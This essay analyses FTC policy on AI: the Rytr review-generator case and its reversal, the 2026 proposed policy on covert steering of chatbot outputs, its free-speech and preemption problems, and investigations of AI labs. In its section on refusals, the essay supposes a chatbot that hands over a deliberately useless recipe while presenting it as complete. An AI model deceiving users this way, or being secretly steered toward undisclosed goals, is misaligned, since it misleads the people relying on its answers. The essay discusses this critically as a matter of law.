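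Like earlier critics, SIIA named no product that another company had shelved. The closest example is Rytr's own review generator, which Holyoak noted the company had already stopped offering when the FTC announced the case. If the tool was lawful and Rytr dropped it because of the investigation, the FTC did drive a lawful product off the market. That would be a real harm, but it would show only the effect on the company under investigation, while SIIA's prediction was about other companies.

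On the other side, Consumer Reports (2024), the product-testing organization, argued that the tool's design made deception overwhelmingly likely. An honest customer would have to replace most of the invented details with real ones, so the draft would save little work. Rytr's website advertised reviews in "four easy steps", none of which was editing. Consumer Reports overstated its case, though, by saying that users could not add their own details. According to the complaint, they could enter keywords and phrases.

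Consumer Reports compared Rytr with Qchex, a service that let customers create checks on any bank account without verifying that they controlled it. The FTC sued Qchex for unfairness and won. Under that precedent, a supplier can be liable for failing to guard against obvious misuse by its customers. But fraudsters had used Qchex to draw on other people's accounts, and the FTC had no comparable evidence against Rytr.

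Truth in Advertising (2024), a nonprofit that campaigns against deceptive marketing, argued that consumers have no financial reason to buy software for writing honest reviews, and that Rytr appeared to market its service to companies and marketers. This is a good argument about heavy users but a weaker one about everyone else, because Rytr also had a free version and a paid subscription covered all 43 use cases.

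In the Consumer Federation of America's *Coalition Submits Comments to FTC On Generative AI Fake Review Case* (2024), a coalition of consumer groups that included EPIC urged the FTC to go further and make companies restrict outputs when a prompt is clearly meant to break the law. The FTC refused to add such a duty. It told the critics that the case was narrow and that offering a review generator was not in itself illegal. That is hard to reconcile with the order, which barred Rytr from selling even a review generator that limited volume and asked users what had actually happened to them. The coalition's remedy would have put a new duty on Rytr but might have let it keep the product.

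### A hypothetical example of the unfairness test

A hypothetical example shows what the FTC would have needed to prove. Suppose a tool like Rytr's produces 100,000 drafts in a year, 80,000 for sellers who want fake praise and 20,000 for customers describing real purchases. Each group posts half its drafts, so 40,000 fake reviews and 10,000 honest ones go online. If each fake review costs its readers $5 in total, because a few buy something worse than they expected, the harm is $200,000. If each honest review is worth $4 in saved time and useful information, the benefit is $40,000. The harm is five times the benefit, and if readers can't spot the fakes, the practice is unfair.

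If review sites block most of the fakes and only 5 percent of the 80,000 appear, those 4,000 reviews cause $20,000 in harm, which is half the benefit, so the tool passes. On these assumptions, the harm would equal the benefit at 8,000 posted fakes, or one in ten of those drafted.

The FTC's figures for Rytr cover only the number of drafts, so they fit either outcome. A court would want some evidence of how many fake reviews reached readers, how much they harmed those readers and how many people used the tool honestly, though it would not insist on exact dollar amounts. As evidence of harm, Consumer Reports cited research linking favorable Yelp reviews to revenue increases of 5 to 9 percent for restaurants. It also cited an experiment by the British consumer group Which? that found inflated ratings made people more likely to choose a product the group had told shoppers to avoid. Neither study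 shows how many of Rytr's drafts anyone posted.

General-purpose chatbots make it harder to weigh the benefits of Rytr's tool against its harms. ChatGPT wrote ten fake five-star reviews of a restaurant in Washington when Consumer Reports asked for them. Because honest reviewers and dishonest sellers can both use a chatbot instead of Rytr's tool, the tool's benefits may be small and banning it may prevent little harm.

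### The reversal

Ferguson became chairman of the FTC in January 2025. In its AI Action Plan, published that July, the White House told the agency to review its existing orders and seek to change or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On December 22 the FTC set aside the Rytr order by a vote of 2–0. This was the first time it had acted on the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. Holyoak had left by then. The five-seat commission had only two members, Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025).

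In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the two commissioners concluded that the 2024 complaint had not described a violation of Section 5. They listed three accepted forms of means and instrumentalities liability: Ferguson's two traditional forms, and supplying a product to someone the supplier knows, or has reason to know, will misuse it. They found that the complaint matched none of them. They also rejected the unfairness charge, saying the 2024 majority had alleged no facts that made injury likely and had ignored the benefits of a drafting aid.

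Some of this reasoning is questionable. The commissioners wrote that the complaint did not accuse Rytr itself of creating deceptive marketing material, but the unfairness charge was that the company had "created false and deceptive written content for consumer reviews". They also mentioned users who had generated "hundreds or even thousands" of reviews, although 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000. Their stronger point was that nobody had alleged that Rytr knew of any fraud.

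The FTC reopened the case because of the AI Action Plan, but the plan adds little to the legal argument, since a White House plan cannot change the meaning of Section 5. The commissioners reasoned that an order without an underlying violation protects nobody and therefore unduly burdens innovation. They did not estimate the burden or name anyone besides Rytr who had experienced it. If the original charges were sound, the commissioners would need separate evidence that the order unduly burdened innovation.

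The reversal also carries less weight than a court ruling. By law the FTC can set aside one of its orders when facts or law have changed or when the public interest requires it, and the commissioners relied on the public interest. Rytr, which stood to be released from a twenty-year order, agreed to the reversal and waived its rights to notice and thirty days to answer. So nobody in the proceeding defended the complaint, and one of the two commissioners deciding had already written a dissent against it, which the order quotes with approval. A future majority could return to the 2024 view just as easily.

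The original settlement has the same weakness, since no judge reviewed it either. The FTC has now taken both sides of the question, and a company that sells a similar tool knows what the current leadership thinks but still doesn't know what a court would decide. Mufarrige (2026), in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, said that the reversal was part of an effort to "reassure the nascent AI industry". The agency was again using one company's case to send a message to all the others, though this time the industry, unlike consumer groups, welcomed the message. The day after the reversal, Ben Winters complained in the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the FTC’s Corporate Pardon of Rytr* (2025) that the decision put technology companies' profits ahead of people.

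### The contrast with Rite Aid

The objections to the Rytr case do not easily apply to the FTC's 2023 order against Rite Aid. According to the FTC, the pharmacy chain's facial recognition had already led to false accusations of shoplifting, mostly against people of color. The agency therefore did not have to predict what a third party might do with a neutral tool or rely on a theory about suppliers and their knowledge.

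SIIA seems to have seen the difference. Its letter calls the FTC's AI cases before Rytr typical of Section 5, and a footnote of examples links to the Rite Aid complaint. Rite Aid settled too, so no court tested that charge either. Holyoak's complaint about the breadth of the Rytr order carries over better to Rite Aid. She thought it wrong to ban a useful product because some people might misuse it. Facial recognition also has lawful uses in a shop, such as correctly identifying a known thief. But the FTC had a stronger reason for a ban in Rite Aid because it could point to people the system had already harmed.

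## The critics and the FTC after Khan

On July 1, 2026, six months after the FTC released Rytr from its order, Ferguson and Meador voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about what they called the suppression of accuracy in AI systems. The policy could affect every company that sells a chatbot. Ferguson had accused Khan's majority of stretching the law, and Khan's critics now had to decide whether he was doing the same.

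### An instruction from the White House

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. In it, he told the FTC to explain how the law on unfair and deceptive practices applies to AI models and when that law preempts, or displaces, state laws that require "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models".

The order singled out Colorado, which had passed a law against algorithmic discrimination. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued the state in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit. A federal court temporarily stopped Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the law. In May the legislature replaced it with rules on disclosure and consumer rights, which take effect in January 2027 and carry penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The FTC wrote in a footnote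 that the new version "poses many of the same concerns".

The FTC missed Trump's March deadline, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as proposed, and the agency does not appear to have adopted a final version since.

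### An implied promise of accuracy

The FTC bases its theory on advertising. AI companies present their products as accurate and helpful, and the agency quotes Anthropic calling its chatbot Claude "safe, accurate, and secure". The agency infers from such claims a promise that each system aims for the best answer it can produce. If a company secretly trains its system to pursue some other goal, its customers don't get what they were led to expect. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the agency's central claim that companies which steer outputs "toward unexpected objectives" are likely to deceive people unless they give adequate disclaimers.

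The FTC's main example is a developer that trains a model to correct "historical injustices" in the facts. The theory doesn't cover ordinary hallucinations, which are false answers caused by a model's technical limits. A company may also choose goals other than accuracy if it tells users prominently, but a sentence in the terms of service is not enough. Its motive is no defense, even if it was trying to obey a state law.

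The FTC said the proposal applied existing law, since Section 5 has no exemption for AI. Khan had argued the same in 2023. The agency also said people rely heavily on chatbots for medical, financial and personal advice, and cited a figure that more than 90 percent of users don't check the answers. Ferguson said he wanted to hear about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends".

Part of this is sound. If a company advertised that it never adjusts factual answers for political reasons while its engineers were doing so, the FTC would have an ordinary deception case. The agency's treatment of slogans as promises is harder to defend. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, objected that phrases such as "Like an expert in your pocket" are puffery, the vague praise that the FTC normally ignores. Sayyed, who ran the agency's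 policy planning office during Trump's first term, pointed out that when an implied claim isn't clear from an advertisement itself, the FTC's own 1983 policy on deception requires evidence, such as a survey, that reasonable consumers understood it that way.

The figure on fact-checking doesn't fill that gap. It may show that people trust chatbots, but they could trust them and still expect a developer to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone. The FTC cited only one news story, about an Anthropic employee's remarks, as evidence that companies distort facts. Sayyed thought that the FTC, which makes advertisers substantiate their claims, should hold itself to a similar standard.

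The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research center that applies economics to legal policy, made a weaker argument against the implied promise. It noted that the major developers warn users about errors, and that OpenAI says accuracy "will never reach 100%". But a user who has been warned about mistakes has not agreed to deliberate distortion.

### The First Amendment objection

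Nearly every critic argued that the Constitution limits what the FTC can do here. The agency has more freedom to regulate commercial speech, such as advertising, than other kinds of speech. Szóka and Jung argued that most chatbot answers are not commercial speech, and that the FTC has never policed noncommercial speech for accuracy or balance. In 2004 its chairman declined to investigate whether Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive, because he saw no way to do so without evaluating the news itself.

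The critics relied heavily on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about state laws that limited how social media companies moderate posts. The Supreme Court said it is not the government's job to correct what it sees as bias in private speech. The critics think the same applies to a developer's choices about training a model, which is plausible but not settled. Sayyed noted that the Court did not decide the status of AI outputs, and that Justice Amy Coney Barrett had flagged the question as open.

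Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"*, thought that Colorado had overstepped by requiring an ideology, but that companies had a right to choose their own. They argued that to enforce its policy, the FTC would have to compare a company's stated values and source code with its model's answers and decide whether the company had described its ideology properly. They asked whether video game makers would also have to announce their politics before releasing a game.

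This is consistent with what Thierer told Congress in 2024, when he objected to regulators inspecting how AI systems work. It also counters the suspicion that R Street's objections to the FTC were really objections to Khan. Purnell and Thierer warned that future administrations would use the same power against speech they disliked.

The FTC's best reply is that it would enforce companies' promises, not judge their opinions. Szóka and Jung answered that the agency can't police a claim of accuracy without policing accuracy. In some cases it can, as one of their own precedents shows. In 1967 the FTC challenged advertisements for a health encyclopedia that supposedly told readers how to prevent most illnesses. It ruled on the advertising but not on the book's contents. Similarly, if a company promised that its chatbot consulted particular sources, and internal records showed that it did not,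 the FTC could prove deception without judging any of the chatbot's answers. Sayyed proposed limiting the policy to such verifiable claims. That limit would leave the FTC with a workable power but exclude most of what the agency says it is worried about.

The FTC's examples make the constitutional problem worse. They include "equity", efforts to avoid disparate impact and "left-wing ideology", and none is right-wing. A court might conclude that the FTC objected to the ideology rather than the secrecy.

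Three digital rights organizations that usually want a more active FTC agreed. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) asked the agency to withdraw the proposal. They argued that no neutral version of a chatbot exists for the FTC to protect. A model trained only to predict text is of little practical use until developers train it further, partly on people's judgments about which answers are better, and those judgments reflect values. The groups also imagined a future commission using the policy against a chatbot's treatment of climate science or vaccines, a fear similar to Purnell and Thierer's.

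The Consumer Federation of America (2026), which had condemned the Rytr reversal, also called for withdrawal, saying that the FTC was claiming powers Congress had never granted. Republicans had made the same complaint about Khan. In 2022 her FTC asked whether Section 5 could support a ban on algorithms that produce discriminatory results. Four years later the agency suggested that a developer who secretly corrects such results may violate Section 5. Both ideas depend on a broad reading of the same few words in Section 5, so together they support the critics' argument about authority more strongly than either does alone.

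### A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request

NetChoice feared that the policy would penalize safety measures. Suppose a company advertises its chatbot as an assistant that always gives the best answer it can, but trains it to decline requests such as how to make a poisonous gas from products sold in a hardware shop. The company discloses this only in a usage policy that few people read. Read literally, the FTC's theory could cover this, because the company put another goal ahead of what the user wanted and didn't disclose it prominently.

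The agency foresaw part of the problem. According to Sayyed, a footnote exempts refusals to produce "unprotected" content, meaning speech the First Amendment does not protect, as well as limits imposed for cybersecurity. But the First Amendment often protects general information about chemistry, even when a poisoner could use it, so the footnote might not cover this refusal.

The ordinary test for deception would probably protect the company. NetChoice (2026) argued that reasonable consumers expect a chatbot to decline to help with dangerous acts. A user who gets an open refusal also knows that no answer is coming. The harder case is a chatbot that gives a deliberately useless recipe and presents it as complete. That might protect the public just as well, but it would mislead the user, and an honest researcher could waste days on the recipe.

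NetChoice wanted to expand the cybersecurity exemption into a general safe harbor that would exempt all "good-faith" safety, integrity and compliance measures from the law on deception. It saw a paradox in a policy that excuses a model's accidental errors but exposes deliberate safeguards to scrutiny. The FTC could answer that a company can disclose a deliberate choice in advance but can't list the mistakes its model will make.

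A company could exploit a safe harbor this wide by describing political steering as an "integrity" measure. Sayyed suggested a narrower one that would protect refusals consistent with a company's disclosed policies. It would cover the chatbot that declines to discuss poisonous gas, if the published policy counts as disclosure, but would be less likely to cover the useless recipe.

NetChoice also asked the FTC to distinguish between developers, which train models, and deployers, which build products on them. For example, a chain of hardware shops might license the model for its chatbot from an AI laboratory. The chain would write the advertisements and design the screen, while the laboratory might not know that the product exists. NetChoice argued that whoever puts the product in front of the public should have to make the disclosure, and that no firm should be liable for a business partner's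 choices outside its knowledge and control.

Ferguson would find this hard to reject, since he had insisted in the Rytr case that a supplier must know, or have reason to know, of a customer's misuse. But it leaves a gap if the laboratory omits hidden steering from its technical documents. The chain doesn't know about the steering and the laboratory has promised consumers nothing, so perhaps neither is liable. The FTC could close the gap by holding laboratories responsible for documents that mislead the companies licensing their models. The Winsted Hosiery case, which concerned false wool labels, is a reasonable precedent.

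### Displacing state law with a policy statement

The critics mostly shared the FTC's dislike of state AI laws. Purnell and Thierer cited a count of more than 1,800 pending AI-related bills, most of them in the states, and argued that companies can't build fifty versions of the same model. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, credited the FTC with drawing attention to the free speech problems in state laws, but urged the agency to use Section 5 with restraint.

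The critics had much less faith in the FTC's method. The agency argued that Section 5 impliedly preempts a state law that conflicts with it. For Colorado, the supposed conflict is that a developer might distort accurate outputs to avoid liability under state law, and so deceive its customers in violation of federal law. But the FTC also said that adequate disclosure prevents deception. As Sayyed pointed out, a company could therefore adjust its model for Colorado, tell its users and comply with both laws. ICLE knew of no state AI law that made it impossible to comply with the FTC Act.

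This seems to me the clearest legal error in the proposal. NetChoice, whose members include xAI, added that the Justice Department had not argued preemption when it challenged Colorado's earlier law alongside xAI. The department relied on the Constitution instead. NetChoice also warned that a company that ignored a state law because of a non-binding federal document would have no real defense in state court.

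Some critics objected to the procedure as much as to the legal theory. In its March letter, *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026), the think tank TechFreedom counted thirteen consumer protection cases involving AI on the FTC's website, none of which appeared to have produced a ruling on the merits. The agency's 1983 statement on deception had summarized decided law, but a statement on AI would have little to summarize. TechFreedom also reminded Ferguson that in 2024, when he dissented from a statement on franchise contracts issued by Khan's FTC, he had criticized agencies that announce "de facto rules through an ostensibly nonbinding Policy Statement".

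Ferguson could reply that he asked for public comments, as TechFreedom had wanted, and that the proposal binds nobody. But companies are already receiving advice about it. The law firm Steptoe's note *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) suggested that they consider whether their public claims match what their models are designed to do, and whether they document decisions about steering. Some of this is good practice anyway, but the advice also shows how a document without legal force can change what companies do before any court has reviewed its legal theory.

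Sayyed argued that if the FTC wanted binding duties for the whole industry, it should make a rule under Section 18. NetChoice preferred that Congress act. It asked the FTC to report on conflicting state laws and recommend a national standard that expressly preempts them. Until then, it wanted a safe harbor for companies that comply with state laws in good faith and disclose that they do, a public list of conflicting laws, and a promise not to enforce the policy retroactively. It said the list would spare small developers the expense of becoming test cases.

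NetChoice's tone changed more than its legal standards. In 2023 it urged Congress to refuse Khan's budget increase. In 2026 it called the proposal "a commendable step" and offered comments meant to strengthen the administration's position. Yet it still told a friendly FTC that the proposal raised First Amendment problems and could not preempt state law. NetChoice's positions do not represent those of Chamber of Progress or the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which have different members and priorities.

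### The 2026 investigations

In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The investigation had begun that summer, and the agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

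The FTC was using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, as it had with OpenAI in 2023. News of the OpenAI investigation came from a leak, but the agency confirmed these subpoenas itself, so any pressure on the rest of the industry comes partly from the FTC. Thierer's earlier worry about intimidation through investigation therefore applies at least as well here. So does Prabhakar's question about whether a demand is proportionate to the events behind it, although one can't answer it without knowing exactly what the FTC asked for.

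The comments from NetChoice and R Street date from July, before the FTC confirmed the subpoenas, so they don't show what either group thinks of the investigation. The absence of a public complaint doesn't mean they approve of it.

Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. This prediction is more specific than most claims about a chilling effect, but it comes from the company under investigation. It also leaves open whether the changes would remove lawful features or repair faulty safeguards.

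Developers could also find the FTC's two projects hard to reconcile. The agency is asking companies about their safeguards while proposing a policy that might treat some undisclosed safeguards as deceptive. A company can probably satisfy both by describing its safety measures prominently, but the FTC has not said how much detail it expects.

Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson questioned the sincerity of AI companies that asked for safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree on limits to AI development. NetChoice had complained that Khan would not step aside from matters involving Meta and Amazon. Anyone who took that complaint seriously should at least ask whether Ferguson's comments raise a similar concern, though they do not show that he has prejudged the consumer protection cases.

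### Presidential control of the agency

Critics of Khan complained partly that one chair had too much discretion over whom to pursue. *Trump v. Slaughter* concerns whether the president can control that discretion by firing commissioners. The FTC Act allows a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court upheld that limit in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*. In March 2025 Trump fired both Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of those faults.

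Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let her removal stand while it considered whether to overrule the 1935 decision. After that order, a commissioner who defied the White House could lose the job at once and could no longer count on a court to restore it.

Supporters of presidential control argue that it makes the agency accountable, because voters can punish a president for the FTC's decisions but can't vote out a commissioner. This is a serious answer to the old complaint about unelected regulators. But presidential control leaves the agency's discretion under Section 5 as broad as before, and it gives the president more influence over which companies the agency investigates and which theories it adopts. For example, Trump ordered the accuracy statement, and Ferguson said the final policy would advance the president's goal of American dominance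 in AI.

Presidential control also affects who is on the commission to object. TechFreedom argued that dissenters expose weak reasoning, and that public comments mattered more than usual because both remaining commissioners belonged to the same party. Ferguson's dissent in the Rytr case supports this, since it eventually became the agency's position. When he proposed the accuracy statement, however, no commissioner from the other party was there to dissent.
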